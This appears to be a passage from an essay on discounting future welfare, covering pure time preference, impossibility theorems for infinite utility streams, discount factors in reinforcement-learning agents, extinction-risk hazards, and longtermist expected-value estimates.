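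Greaves sets out an argument for impartiality from the economist Tyler Cowen. It starts from the Pareto principle: an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, and her life would go slightly better in the next, with everyone else's welfare unchanged. By the Pareto principle, it is better if she lives later. But at a pure time preference of 1% a year, delaying her life by a century cuts its weight to 0.37, so a discounter would count the delay as an improvement only if her later life contained more than about 2.7 times as much welfare.

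Beard and Kaczmarek would accept that Sarah's welfare is worth just as much in the next century. They argue that people may still care less about later welfare from their own place in time, as parents may take a special interest in their own children. Cowen's argument therefore works best against someone who thinks later welfare is worth less from every point of view.

Someone who discounts later welfare must also decide whether the discount applies to the past. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated in 2008 that, at 5% a year, saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 would have justified burning about 1.2 billion people alive in 2008. The same rate would justify sparing one person from torture today even if 168 people were tortured a century later as a result. Yudkowsky compares this discounting to racial discrimination. He suspects that people tolerate the discounting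 because it gives them the most weight among everyone alive now or later.

Applying the rate only from the present onwards lets a discounter avoid the calculation about Bruno, but it doesn't affect the example about torture. It also means that every generation puts itself first. People in 2126 could share our discount rate and still regret what we did to them, and we can foresee that regret now.

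Yudkowsky also criticized AI designers who, unable to make the mathematics work for an endless future, proposed a planning horizon of a thousand years. He thought such a system would let the galaxy explode in year 1,001. A system whose goal was to satisfy human preferences might not, because people alive in year 1,000 wouldn't want to live in a galaxy that was about to explode. But then the far future would be safe only to the extent that people within the horizon cared about it.

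### Partiality

The economist Kenneth Arrow defended time preference as a form of permissible partiality. Parents may put their own children before strangers, so perhaps a generation may put itself before its descendants. This argument seems to fail for most of the people a policy affects, since we have no closer tie to a stranger born in 2100 than to one born in 2200. Mogensen argues in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that this kind of limitation largely disappears when the global community decides as a whole. As Beard and Kaczmarek explain his view, no future person is a stranger to humanity today, because the next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and each later generation is more distantly related to us.

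Greaves reports a reply, made by Cowen and Parfit among others, that a father who saves his own child from drowning needn't think the other children's lives are worth less. We can likewise count later welfare in full and still claim permission to favour people close to us. The reply separates how good an outcome is from how much morality requires us to sacrifice for it.

A defender could answer that the discount function was only meant to combine the two into practical advice, but an exponential function combines them badly. Mogensen concedes that distance in the family tree is what ultimately matters, not distance in time. A philosopher surveyed by Nesje and colleagues suggested a version of partiality, based on the Confucian idea of differentiated love, in which the discount rate falls to zero after a few generations. If the weights levelled off at a tenth, a catastrophe a thousand years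 away would still count for a tenth as much as the same catastrophe today. At a constant 1% discount rate, it would count for less than a twenty-thousandth as much.

### Respect for what people want

One argument is that a democratic government should use its citizens' pure time preference, even if philosophers disapprove, because people do discount the future and the government is supposed to carry out their wishes. In *A Philosopher's Guide to Discounting*, Mintz-Woo (2021) calls those who set the discount rate from people's stated or observed preferences descriptivists, and those who also use other considerations, such as moral theory, prescriptivists.

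In the early twentieth century, the economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic reply that the state should protect the future, to some degree, against our irrational discounting and our preference for ourselves over our descendants. The democratic argument also lets the living vote on how to divide things between themselves and people who can't vote. Even if we consider only the living, it matters which of their preferences we count. Someone who spends her own pension early hasn't asked the government to neglect her great-grandchildren. If voters do want less protection for later generations, a government has a democratic reason to listen, but that wouldn't show that the voters are right.

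### How much must the present sacrifice?

If later welfare counts as much as present welfare, and investment makes later people better off, people today may have to save much of their income. Arrow calculated that, under plausible-looking assumptions, zero pure time preference would require them to save more than two thirds.

We can see where such numbers come from in the simplest growth model. All income comes from capital, which earns a fixed return r. If people save a fraction s of their income, the economy grows at a rate of sr. By the Ramsey equation, the best growth rate satisfies r = δ + ηg. Substituting g = sr gives

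s = (1 − δ/r) / η

With δ = 0 and η = 1.5, the best saving rate is 67%. If r is 4%, raising δ to 1% reduces the best saving rate to 50%.

Greaves points out that this objection is in one way more compelling than the familiar complaint that utilitarianism asks the rich to give away nearly everything. The rich would be giving to people in desperate need, whereas we would be making sacrifices for people who are already richer than we are.

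Partha Dasgupta and other economists conclude that η must be higher, rather than δ, which means that extra consumption does even less for the rich than Arrow supposed. With δ = 0 and η = 3, the best saving rate falls to 33%. Technical progress lowers it further, because later people will be richer whether or not we save. Cowen and Parfit's reply also applies here, since a limit on what morality can demand of us is no reason to give anyone's welfare less weight.

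A positive δ is also a blunt way to prevent excessive saving. The 1% rate that reduces saving from 67% to 50% also removes nearly all the weight of welfare a thousand years from now, including welfare we could protect with very little sacrifice. A direct cap on sacrifice would avoid this.

Beard and Kaczmarek propose a related defence based on equality. If later generations will have better lives, fairness may favour the present one. Parfit objected that some later people will be badly off, and that it is wrong to discount their welfare because they happen to live alongside luckier people. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that their rich contemporaries should be the ones to help them. Still, this is a reason to give less weight to people who are better off, and it would favour later people if welfare fell. (Equal weighting also leads to paradoxes if the future never ends, which is a separate problem.)

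### What the experts say

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, surveyed economists and philosophers who had published on social discounting. In 2014, 197 of the 627 economists they identified responded, and in 2016 and 2017, 29 of 46 philosophers did. The researchers asked for a real discount rate on consumption over horizons of more than a century, and separately for δ, η and expected growth.

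Economists and philosophers both recommended a long-run discount rate of 2.27% on average, with medians of 2.0% for economists and 2.4% for philosophers. A rate of 2% was acceptable to 77% of the economists and to all but one of the philosophers who gave a range. But only 11 of the 29 philosophers named a long-run rate. Almost all 29 wrote comments, and several objected to the whole framework. With only 11 answers from philosophers, a statistical test would detect only a large difference between the professions.

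Philosophers and economists did differ on the rate of pure time preference, δ. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues' working-paper version of the study, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, reports a median δ of zero among philosophers and 0.5% among economists. Zero was the most common answer in both groups, but only 25% of economists gave it, compared with 64% of philosophers. Some of the positive answers don't express pure time preference, since the most frequent reason among respondents who argued for a positive δ was the risk of extinction.

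As Mintz-Woo notes, agreement on the overall rate doesn't determine δ. Market returns don't determine it either. Only about a fifth of each group gave an overall rate equal to their own δ + ηg, so many of them must have arrived at the rate some other way.

Nesje and colleagues also put the median parameters into a model of the climate and the economy. For the ten philosophers who gave both numbers, the medians were δ = 0.075% and η = 1.25, though none of them held that exact combination. For economists, the medians were 0.5% and 1. The recommended policies were almost identical, and both limited warming to about 1.4°C by 2100. The estimated damage from an extra tonne of carbon dioxide in 2020 was $219 with the philosophers' medians and $227 with the economists'.

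The philosophers' lower δ and higher η roughly cancel out as long as the economy grows. At 1.7% growth, both pairs give a consumption discount rate of 2.2%. But welfare a thousand years from now keeps 47% of its weight under the philosophers' δ and 0.7% under the economists'.

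## Can an agent weigh every moment of an endless future equally?

If pure time preference is a mistake, an agent should apparently add up welfare at all dates with equal weights. This works if the future is finite, but an endless sum may fail to rank the agent's options. Suppose a civilization can have either one or two units of welfare every year forever. Both totals are infinite, so an agent that compares them will be indifferent, even though the second option is better in every year. Discounting breaks the tie, since with an annual discount factor of 0.99 the totals are 100 and 200.

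The future may well be finite, but Ord (2025) argues in *Evaluating the Infinite* that the problem remains unless the agent is certain of this. Even an agent that is sure of eventual extinction can have an infinite life expectancy if it doesn't know how low the yearly risk is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), Frank Ramsey assumed an endless future in his work on saving for a practical reason. A planner who stops counting at some date must still decide what to leave behind in case the world continues, which requires a view about what happens afterwards.

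### The impossibility theorems

Economists have looked for a better way to score endless streams. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that some innocent-looking assumptions about the score imply impatience, at least for broad classes of streams. The History of Economic Thought Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five:

- **Continuity:** small changes to a stream change its score only slightly.
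- **Sensitivity:** a change in the first period alone can affect the score.
- **Non-complementarity:** the ranking of later periods doesn't depend on what happens in the first, or vice versa.
- **Stationarity:** if two streams have the same first period, deleting it and moving everything else forward doesn't change their ranking.
- **Boundedness:** there is a best stream and a worst one.

The source of the impatience is easiest to see when the score is a weighted sum. Stationarity then requires each period's weight to be the same multiple γ of the weight before it. If γ were 1 or more, the stream (1, 1, 1, …) would have an infinite score, which boundedness rules out, so γ must be below 1.

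Koopmans didn't assume anything about fairness between generations. In *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, Diamond (1965) introduced a fairness axiom, now called anonymity, under which a stream remains exactly as good if two generations swap welfare levels. He showed that no continuous score can satisfy both anonymity and the Pareto principle, under which a stream is better if some generation gains and none loses.

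Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, proved that no numerical score, even a discontinuous one, satisfies both Pareto and anonymity. Their result holds even if each generation's welfare can take only two values, as *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) notes.

We can prove the two-value case by contradiction. Suppose such a score exists. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 in some order as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generation n has welfare 1 if qₙ < r and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one of its zeros raised to 1. By Pareto, y(r) scores higher than x(r), which leaves a gap between their scores.

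For any larger number s, the stream x(s) has all the ones in x(r) and infinitely many more, while y(r) has only one more than x(r). If that extra one falls where x(s) has a zero, we can swap two generations in y(r) to move it to a place where x(s) has a one. By anonymity the swap doesn't affect the score, so by Pareto x(s) scores higher than y(r). So the gaps for different values of r never overlap. Each gap must contain a fraction of its own, but there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so no such score exists.

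This argument shows that no way of scoring all the streams with real numbers can satisfy both anonymity and Pareto. It doesn't show that treating generations equally is unfair or incoherent. An agent can drop anonymity and discount the future, drop Pareto, or compare streams without giving each one a real number.

### Comparing running totals

The economists Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and Tjalling Koopmans took the last option in 1965 with the overtaking criterion. One stream is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. In symbols, x is better than y if there is a date T such that, for every t > T,

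x₁ + x₂ + … + xₜ > y₁ + y₂ + … + yₜ

For example, (0, 2, 2, 2, …) beats (5, 1, 1, 1, …). Its running total is behind for five periods, level in the sixth and ahead forever after. But the criterion can't rank (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) against (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …). Their running totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, so the lead changes in every period.

The ranking must have some gaps like this to be usable. Ord cites proofs that any ranking that satisfies Pareto and anonymity either leaves some pairs unranked or depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that guarantees certain objects exist without showing how to construct them. Nobody could write out a complete ranking of this kind as a rule for an agent to follow.

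Ord prefers to keep numerical values but use a richer number system, the hyperreals, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. He treats the whole sequence of running totals as a number. The stream (1, 1, 1, …) has running totals 1, 2, 3, …, which he calls ω. Then (2, 2, 2, …) is worth 2ω and (0, 1, 1, …) is worth ω − 1. The rankings that hold however the hyperreals are constructed exactly match those of the overtaking criterion, but Ord's values also show how much better one stream is than another. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed in 1979 that a civilization could live forever on finite energy by hibernating for exponentially longer periods between spells of activity. An ordinary sum makes this as good as constant activity. Ord estimates that it may be worth only about log(ω), which is far smaller than ω.

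Even these methods can't be impartial in every sense. The sequences (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) differ only in the second period. Both contain infinitely many ones and zeros, so we can turn either into the other by rearranging infinitely many periods. If rearrangement never mattered, they would be equally good, but by Pareto the second is better. Similarly, putting an empty period before (1, 2, 3, …) produces (0, 1, 2, 3, …), which is one unit worse in every period. Anyone who accepts Pareto must count that delay as a loss, even with no pure time preference.

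### Comparisons that hold at any discount rate

In another essay, *Robust longterm comparisons*, Ord looks for comparisons between options that don't require us to settle the discount rate. Some follow from simple arithmetic. Let dₜ be the advantage of one option over another at date t, and let Sₜ be its lead in the running total. If the lead stays bounded and the weights wₜ fall towards zero, the weighted advantage is

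Σ wₜdₜ = Σ (wₜ − wₜ₊₁)Sₜ

If the weights never rise with delay, the differences in brackets are never negative. So under exponential or hyperbolic discounting at any rate, an option is worth at least as much as another if its running total never falls below the other's. For instance, (3, 1, 2, 2, …) is worth more than (1, 2, 2, 2, …) because its running total starts two units ahead and then stays one unit ahead.

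This won't settle most disputes about the far future, in which one option is better now and the other is better later. Given a choice between (5, 1, 1, …) and (0, 2, 2, …), an agent with a discount factor below 5/6 chooses the first, while a more patient agent chooses the second. If each period is a year, this threshold corresponds to a discount rate of about 18%.

### When waiting is always better

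An endless future can also leave an agent without a best option even when every total is finite. Suppose an asset doubles in value each year and the agent can consume it only once. Consuming it in year n yields 2ⁿ units of welfare, so each year is better than the one before. If the agent repeatedly chooses the better of "now" and "next year", it never consumes the asset and gets nothing, which is worse than consuming it in any year.

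The overtaking criterion ranks all these plans correctly. It puts later stopping dates above earlier ones and the plan that never stops in last place, but no plan ranks first.

Discounting gives the agent a best time to stop only if the discount rate ρ is at least ln 2, or about 69% a year. At lower rates, the discounted value of stopping in year n, 2ⁿe^(−ρn), keeps growing with n. At higher rates, the agent consumes the asset immediately. A yearly risk of losing the asset has the same effect if it exceeds one half. With a fixed horizon of 50 years, the agent waits until year 50 and gets about 10¹⁵ units. But if the horizon is always 50 years away, the agent never consumes the asset.

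The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case without growth, from the economist David Gale. An endless line of generations must share a cake that never spoils. Each extra slice does less good for someone who has already eaten, so we can improve any unequal division by evening it out. But the only equal division gives everyone nothing, which is worse than any other, so no division is best.

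Discounting solves this problem by giving later generations less. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption and the discount rate is 1%, the best plan is to eat 1% of the remaining cake each year. People a thousand years from now get about 1/22,000 of what people get today. A fixed horizon of a thousand years would instead give everyone before that date an equal slice and leave nothing for anyone after it.

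Ramsey found a way to avoid discounting in some cases. He assumed that welfare has an upper limit, which he called Bliss, and looked for the plan with the smallest total shortfall from it. If the shortfall is 1/2 in the first year and halves every year after that, the total shortfall is 1, even though total welfare is infinite. This works only if society can approach Bliss fast enough, as it can in the simple growth model behind the 67% saving rate.

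Discounting can even be a worse guide than equal weighting. Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal studied an economy that needs both machines and an exhaustible resource. They showed that if welfare is discounted at any positive rate, consumption under the best plan eventually falls towards zero. Robert Solow showed that with equal weights, consumption in such an economy could rise indefinitely.

### Artificial agents that never stop

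Designers of artificial agents face the same problem when they specify what an agent should maximize. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps and receives a numerical reward after each one. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers rewards between 0 and 1. This rules out an asset that doubles forever, but waiting can still leave the agent with nothing. In his example, the agent can claim a single reward of (k − 1)/k at step k, which is 0 at step 1, then 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. An agent with a known lifetime of m steps claims it at step m. As m grows without limit, the agent waits forever.

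An agent that looks only a few steps ahead, as chess programs do, can put off a reward forever. If the reward grows at each step, an agent with a two-step horizon always plans to claim it at the next step and never does. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use a similar example to show how badly time inconsistency can turn out, though they think serious cases are rare in games. Planning over a fixed lifetime is time-consistent, but the designer has to know that lifetime in advance.

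An agent that discounts exponentially, with any discount factor γ below 1, eventually stops because the rewards are bounded. At step k, waiting one more step is worthwhile only if γ > 1 − 1/k². An agent with γ = 0.98 stops at step 8 and receives 7/8, while one with γ = 0.999 stops at step 32 and receives 31/32. In other tasks, a short horizon can lose the agent substantial reward. Hutter measures the horizon by the number of steps that hold half the total weight, which is only about 14 when γ = 0.95. For any γ below 1, some task requires a longer horizon than the agent has.

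Hutter also considers weights that depend on the agent's age k, much like those in Ahmed's example. With weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), half the remaining weight at any age falls within the next k steps. The agent still starts out impatient, and in the waiting example it would claim the reward at step 2 and receive 1/2.

A designer who wants no discounting can have the agent maximize the long-run average reward, which is the limit of the total over the first m steps divided by m. This average is higher for (2, 2, 2, …) than for (1, 1, 1, …), but it is unaffected by anything that happens during a finite period. A million bad years followed by endless good ones have the same average as endless good years from the start. An agent that cares only about the average therefore has no reason to prevent those million bad years if what follows would be the same. A single reward, such as the one in Hutter's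 example, also adds nothing to the average, no matter when the agent claims it.

| Streams compared | Ordinary total | Long-run average | Overtaking | Discounting, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 2, 2, …), B = (1, 1, 1, …) | Tie | A | A | A |
| A = (1, 1, 1, …), B = (0, 1, 1, …) | Tie | Tie | A | A |
| A = (5, 1, 1, …), B = (0, 2, 2, …) | Tie | B | B | A |
| A = (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, …), B = (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, …) | Tie | Tie | No ranking | A |

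The long-run average reward may not exist. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight and so on. Its average so far keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. Hutter proved that if the long-run average settles, and the discounted average of future rewards also settles as the agent ages, the two must be equal. This holds for any discount weights that never rise and have a finite total. When both averages settle, the choice of weights doesn't change the agent's measured long-run performance, though it can still affect which actions the agent takes.

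### Do these results support pure time preference?

They support it only for someone who insists on scoring every endless stream with a real number and on keeping the Pareto principle. Koopmans himself was uncomfortable with his result, according to *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*. Rationality doesn't seem to require such a score, since an agent can often choose well by comparing running totals.

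The theorems also don't justify any particular discount rate. If welfare at each date is bounded, a rate of one in a billion a year makes every total finite and leaves welfare a thousand years away with 99.9999% of its weight. An agent could accept all of Koopmans's axioms and still care a great deal about the far future. The doubling asset does require a high rate, but the 69% figure comes from how fast the asset grows. If the asset tripled each year instead, the required rate would be 110%, but that wouldn't mean later people had become less important.

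Pure time preference would also change choices that involve no infinities. Ord thinks it would be rash to change our values in ordinary cases out of fear that they don't work in infinite ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's discussion is more sympathetic to discounting. It holds that we should test any ethical principle, including equal weighting, by its consequences in a range of plausible economies. That is reasonable, but we should test discounting the same way, and it gives bad results where it lets consumption fall towards zero even though a sustainable path exists.

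The designer of an artificial agent still needs a rule that a computer can follow, and a discount factor close to 1 is often sensible. Hutter warns that letting the factor approach 1 can produce very poor behaviour, so the designer has to fix a value in advance. She can base it on how long the agent's tasks take, without assuming that later rewards matter less.

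## How much should the risk of extinction reduce the weight of the future?

An agent with no pure time preference may value a good life in the year 3000 as much as one today, but it still has to account for the chance that no one will be alive then. As with the town behind the sea wall, a constant hazard rate h reduces the weight of welfare t years away to e^(−ht), just as a discount rate of h would.

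Some published estimates of h are high enough to matter. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* cites the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will not survive the next century, or about 0.7% a year. In an informal survey at a 2008 workshop on catastrophic risks, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 19%, or about 0.23% a year. If these hazards stayed constant, the chance of surviving a thousand years would be 0.1% on Rees's estimate and 10% on the workshop's. Stern's allowance of 0.1% a year gives 37%.

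### A discount rate that the agent can change

Two governments could both discount welfare at 1% a year for different reasons. The first has no pure time preference and faces a 1% annual risk of extinction, while the second has a pure time preference of 0.9% and faces a 0.1% risk. If every year of survival is equally good, both value the whole future 100 times as much as the present year. Permanently halving the risk of extinction would raise that multiple to 200 for the first government but only to about 105 for the second.

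A treasury that builds extinction risk into a fixed discount rate will undervalue projects that reduce that risk, such as asteroid defence, because reducing the risk should also lower the rate.

The hazard may also fall without any such project. If it varies over time, the probability of surviving to t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

If the hazard is 1% a year today and halves every century, its integral over all future time is about 1.44, so the chance of surviving indefinitely is e^(−1.44), or about 24%. Welfare a million years away therefore keeps almost a quarter of its weight. With a constant 1% hazard, welfare a thousand years away would keep less than 0.005% of its weight.

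### When the hazard is unknown

The weight of the far future can hold up well even if the hazard never falls, provided the agent is unsure how high it is. Suppose the yearly hazard is either 0.1% or 2%, with equal odds:

| Years from now | Survival if the hazard is 0.1% | Survival if it is 2% | Expected survival | Average discount rate to that date | Probability of the low hazard, given survival |
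|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 14% | 52% | 0.65% | 87% |
| 300 | 74% | 0.2% | 37% | 0.33% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.0000002% | 18% | 0.17% | Almost 100% |

The average rate falls because a civilization that faces the high hazard will probably not last long. Surviving a century is evidence that the hazard was low all along. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the low hazard rises from 50% to 0.905/(0.905 + 0.135), or 87%.

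Averaging the two hazards and then discounting at 1.05% a year gives a survival probability of 0.003% after a thousand years, which is too low by a factor of more than 6,000.

Even if the low hazard had only a 1% chance of being correct, it would account for most of the expected survival beyond about year 240. The chance of surviving a thousand years would be 0.37%, nearly two million times what it would be if the hazard were known to be 2%. Doubt about the low hazard reduces the weight of the far future by a roughly constant factor, whereas a known high hazard reduces it further every year.

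### Sozou's derivation of hyperbolic discounting

The evolutionary theorist Peter Sozou extended this reasoning from two possible hazards to a continuous range. He considered ordinary rewards that might never arrive. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the examples of a rival raiding an animal's food store and a borrower defaulting. In *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, Sozou (1998) explained that a recipient who knows the hazard should discount exponentially, but experimental subjects behave as though the hazard falls with delay.

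Suppose the recipient thinks low hazards are more likely than high ones and gives hazard h a probability density of (1/k)e^(−h/k), where k is the average hazard. The expected chance of receiving the reward after a delay of t is then

∫₀^∞ (1/k) e^(−h/k) e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function, with k now measuring expected danger instead of dislike of waiting. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* points out that Sozou's assumptions don't include impatience.

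If the chance of surviving t years is 1/(1 + kt), where k is the average extinction hazard, a hazard of 1% a year gives a 9% chance of surviving a thousand years. The formula also gives the infinite life expectancy that Ord warned of, because 1/(1 + kt) falls too slowly for its total over all future years to be finite.

Does Sozou's result make the hyperbolic discounter's changes of mind rational? The shape of the curve alone doesn't. Recall the agent with k = 0.1 per day who planned to wait for 15 units on day 37 rather than take 10 on day 30, and then took the 10 when the day came. If its discounting reflects an unknown hazard, it has learned something by day 30, because both offers still stand. After surviving for a time T, its average hazard falls to

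k′ = k/(1 + kT)

which is 0.025 per day here. The 15 units are now worth 15/(1 + 0.025 × 7) = 12.8, so the agent sticks to its plan. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), a blog post on these results, makes the same point with a promise that is still good after 80 months: it will probably last another 20. An agent that forgets this evidence and goes back to k = 0.1 every morning is making a mistake.

Other evidence can justify a reversal. Suppose the agent hears on day 30 that the person who owes it the reward has stopped paying other people, and raises its estimate of the hazard to 10% a day. The 15 units are now worth only 15e^(−0.7) = 7.4, so it should take the 10. This reversal is consistent because the agent has learned something new. Likewise, someone who trusts an old friend to pay next week may reasonably demand immediate payment from a stranger. An experimenter who records only the amounts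 and dates could mistake either choice for weakness of will.

A civilization could change its mind for the same reason. Suppose it thinks its annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%. It would plan to give up one unit of welfare in year 100 for 1.5 units in year 200, because if it survived through year 100, the later benefit would be worth 1.2 units at that point. If scientists then discovered that the risk was 2%, the benefit would be worth only 0.2 units, and the civilization should drop the plan.

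### Uncertain interest rates

Weitzman's argument for falling discount rates uses nearly the same mathematics, but it concerns returns on investment rather than survival. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he considered several scenarios for the long-run interest rate. Scenario j has probability pⱼ, and a dollar at time t is worth aⱼ(t) today if that scenario comes true. If the interest rate in each scenario is a constant rⱼ, the discount rate at time t is

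R(t) = Σ wⱼ(t) rⱼ, where wⱼ(t) = pⱼaⱼ(t) / Σ pᵢaᵢ(t)

The weights wⱼ shift towards the scenario with the lowest interest rate, because its discount factor shrinks most slowly. As t grows, R(t) approaches the lowest possible rate, no matter how improbable that rate is. Weitzman also showed that R(t) falls at a speed equal to the variance of the possible rates under these weights. If rates of 1% and 5% are equally likely, R(t) starts at 3%, falls by about 0.04 percentage points in the first year, and is below 1.1% after a century.

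The size of the reduction depends on the form of discounting. Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko (2017) proved that a hyperbolic discounter who is unsure of the discount rate, k, should discount the far future using the harmonic mean of the possible rates. If k is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, that mean is about 1.7%, so the higher rate still affects the result no matter how distant the future is.

In the extinction example, wⱼ is also the probability that a surviving civilization should give to hazard j. It has no such meaning for interest rates, since people don't learn that the interest rate is low just by being alive in 2126. Interest rates and hazards also affect different goods. A high interest rate reduces the present value of a distant pound but not the weight of its recipient's welfare, whereas a high hazard means there may be no recipient.

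Gollier's objection that we could average future values instead of present ones is also weaker when applied to survival. The chance of surviving a thousand years is the average of the chances under each possible hazard rate, so an agent that maximizes expected welfare has to use that average.

Weitzman's scenarios each have an interest rate that settles down. In *Hyperbolic Discounting Is Rational*, Farmer and Geanakoplos let the rate keep changing unpredictably. In the version that the blog post describes, the rate follows a geometric random walk, so each change multiplies it by some factor. Suppose the rate is 4% for the first century and then either halves or doubles at the start of each later century, with even odds. The average of the possible rates rises from 4% to 5% and then to 6.25%. But if we average the discount factors, the effective rate falls from 4% to 2.7% and then to 1.6%,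 because the paths on which the rate halves retain most of the value.

In Farmer and Geanakoplos's model, the weight of a distant payment eventually falls roughly as 1/√t, so a payment four times as far away is worth about half as much, and the long-run discount rate approaches zero.

### What historical bond prices show

This result holds only if interest rates can drift down and stay low. If they tend to return to a known average, low rates don't last and the discount rate settles at a positive value. Newell and Pizer, in *Discounting the Distant Future* (2000), fitted both kinds of model to two centuries of US interest rates and found that the data were not enough to distinguish them.

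A later paper with the same main title uses a model in which rates return to an average. Farmer, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2023), in *Discounting the distant future*, studied British and American government bonds, with some British records going back to 1694. After subtracting inflation, they found that interest rates had been negative about a third of the time, which rules out many standard models. Theirs allows negative rates, and its long-run discount rate is

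r∞ = m + qσ/α − σ²/(2α²)

Here m is the average short-term rate, σ measures the size of the random shocks, α is how fast the rate returns to its average, and q is the extra return that investors demand for bearing risk. For the United States, the three terms are about 0.8%, 1.8% and −0.4%, so the long-run rate is 2.2%. The British rate is 1.7%.

Uncertainty lowers the long-run rate, as Weitzman argued, but the risk premium raises it by more. The effect of uncertainty is small because shocks in this model typically fade within a year or two. Farmer and colleagues estimate the rate at 0.8% to 2.6% for Britain and 1.4% to 3.1% for the United States. They consider these ranges too narrow, if anything, because the estimates assume the model is right. They conclude that a rate of 2% or less is plausible. At 2%, a payment due in a century would be worth about 14% of its face value today.

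Too many other things affect bond yields for us to infer either the extinction hazard or the rate of pure time preference from them.

### How long does the effect of an action last?

An agent that wants to improve the far future needs more than survival. The year 100,000 may be full of happy people and still be unaffected by anything we do today. Tarsney models this possibility with "exogenous nullifying events", which cancel the effect of an earlier action.

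Suppose we prevent an extinction that would have happened in the next thousand years. A later catastrophe could cancel the benefit by destroying the civilization we saved. The benefit could also end because, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might eventually have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere to take our place. If such events occur at a constant rate r, the chance that our action still makes a difference after t years is e^(−rt).

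Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life, which he takes as one unit of value. The other option is to reduce the risk of extinction, and its expected value is

EV = p ∫₀ᵀ [v_E + v_S · n(s(t − t₀))] e^(−rt) dt

where time starts a thousand years from now and n(x) is the number of stars within x light years of Earth. He chose mostly cautious values for the other parameters:

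| Parameter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Increase in the chance of surviving the next thousand years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| v_E | Value of civilization on Earth | 6 billion healthy life-years per year |
| v_S | Value of each settled star | 300 million healthy life-years per year |
| s | Speed of settlement | One tenth of light speed |
| t₀ | Start of settlement | 0 |
| T | Date when the last stars burn out | 10¹⁴ years |

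To estimate p, he assumed that humanity could lower the risk by at least one percentage point if it devoted all its labour to the task for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour.

With these values, reducing extinction risk is worth more than the public health programmes only if r is below 0.000135 a year, or about one nullifying event every 7,400 years. Near this threshold, nearly all the value comes from stars in the Milky Way, and the integral is close to 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶/r⁴. Halving r therefore makes reducing extinction risk about sixteen times as valuable. At r = 0.00001, it is worth about 33,000 times as much as the public health programmes, and nearly all of that value arrives within one or two million years.

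If humanity never settles other stars, the v_S term disappears. Tarsney then ends the calculation after 500 million years, when the ageing Sun might make Earth uninhabitable. The threshold falls to 0.000000012 a year, or one event every 83 million years, which he considers extremely demanding. But the threshold is very sensitive to p and v_E. It rises to 0.006 a year if $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion and future civilization in the Solar System is a hundred times as valuable as today's.

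As with the two hazards, uncertainty about r favours the far future. Suppose we give interstellar settlement a one in a thousand chance and, if it happens, a one in a thousand chance that r is at most one in a million. Those possibilities alone make the project worth about 47 times as much as public health. Tarsney concludes that an agent who simply maximizes expected value should probably give priority to the far future, though perhaps on a scale of thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

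Tarsney is less comfortable with how the argument reaches its conclusion. The project has only a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance of making any difference to survival, and most of its value may depend on several further unlikely events. Many people doubt that tiny chances of enormous benefits should determine what we do. The inputs are also matters of judgement. Tarsney thinks we should assign a probability of at least one in a million to a future in which computers around each star run vast numbers of happy minds, while an anonymous reviewer suggested that the figure could be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

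### If the danger never passes

People who think extinction is likely often conclude that reducing the risk is especially valuable. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this doesn't follow if the risk stays high, because whatever we save this century will probably perish soon afterwards.

A simple model shows why. Suppose every century has the same value and the same extinction risk q. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives, starting with this one, is (1 − q)/q. If we removed all of this century's risk and none of the later risk, the number would be 1/q. The difference is one century, whatever q is. At a risk of 20% per century, we would go from four expected centuries to five, and at 1%, from 99 to 100. When the risk is higher, removing it raises our chance of surviving this century by more, but the future we save is proportionally shorter.

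Permanently halving the risk of extinction is far more valuable than halving it temporarily. If the risk is 1% a year, halving it forever adds 100 years to humanity's life expectancy, while halving it for only a century adds 39.

The usual reply is that we live in what Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk will fall sharply. Suppose the risk is 20% per century during the perils and 0.1% per century afterwards:

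| Length of the dangerous period, including this century | Expected centuries gained by removing this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 200 |
| 10 centuries | 28 |
| 20 centuries | 3.9 |
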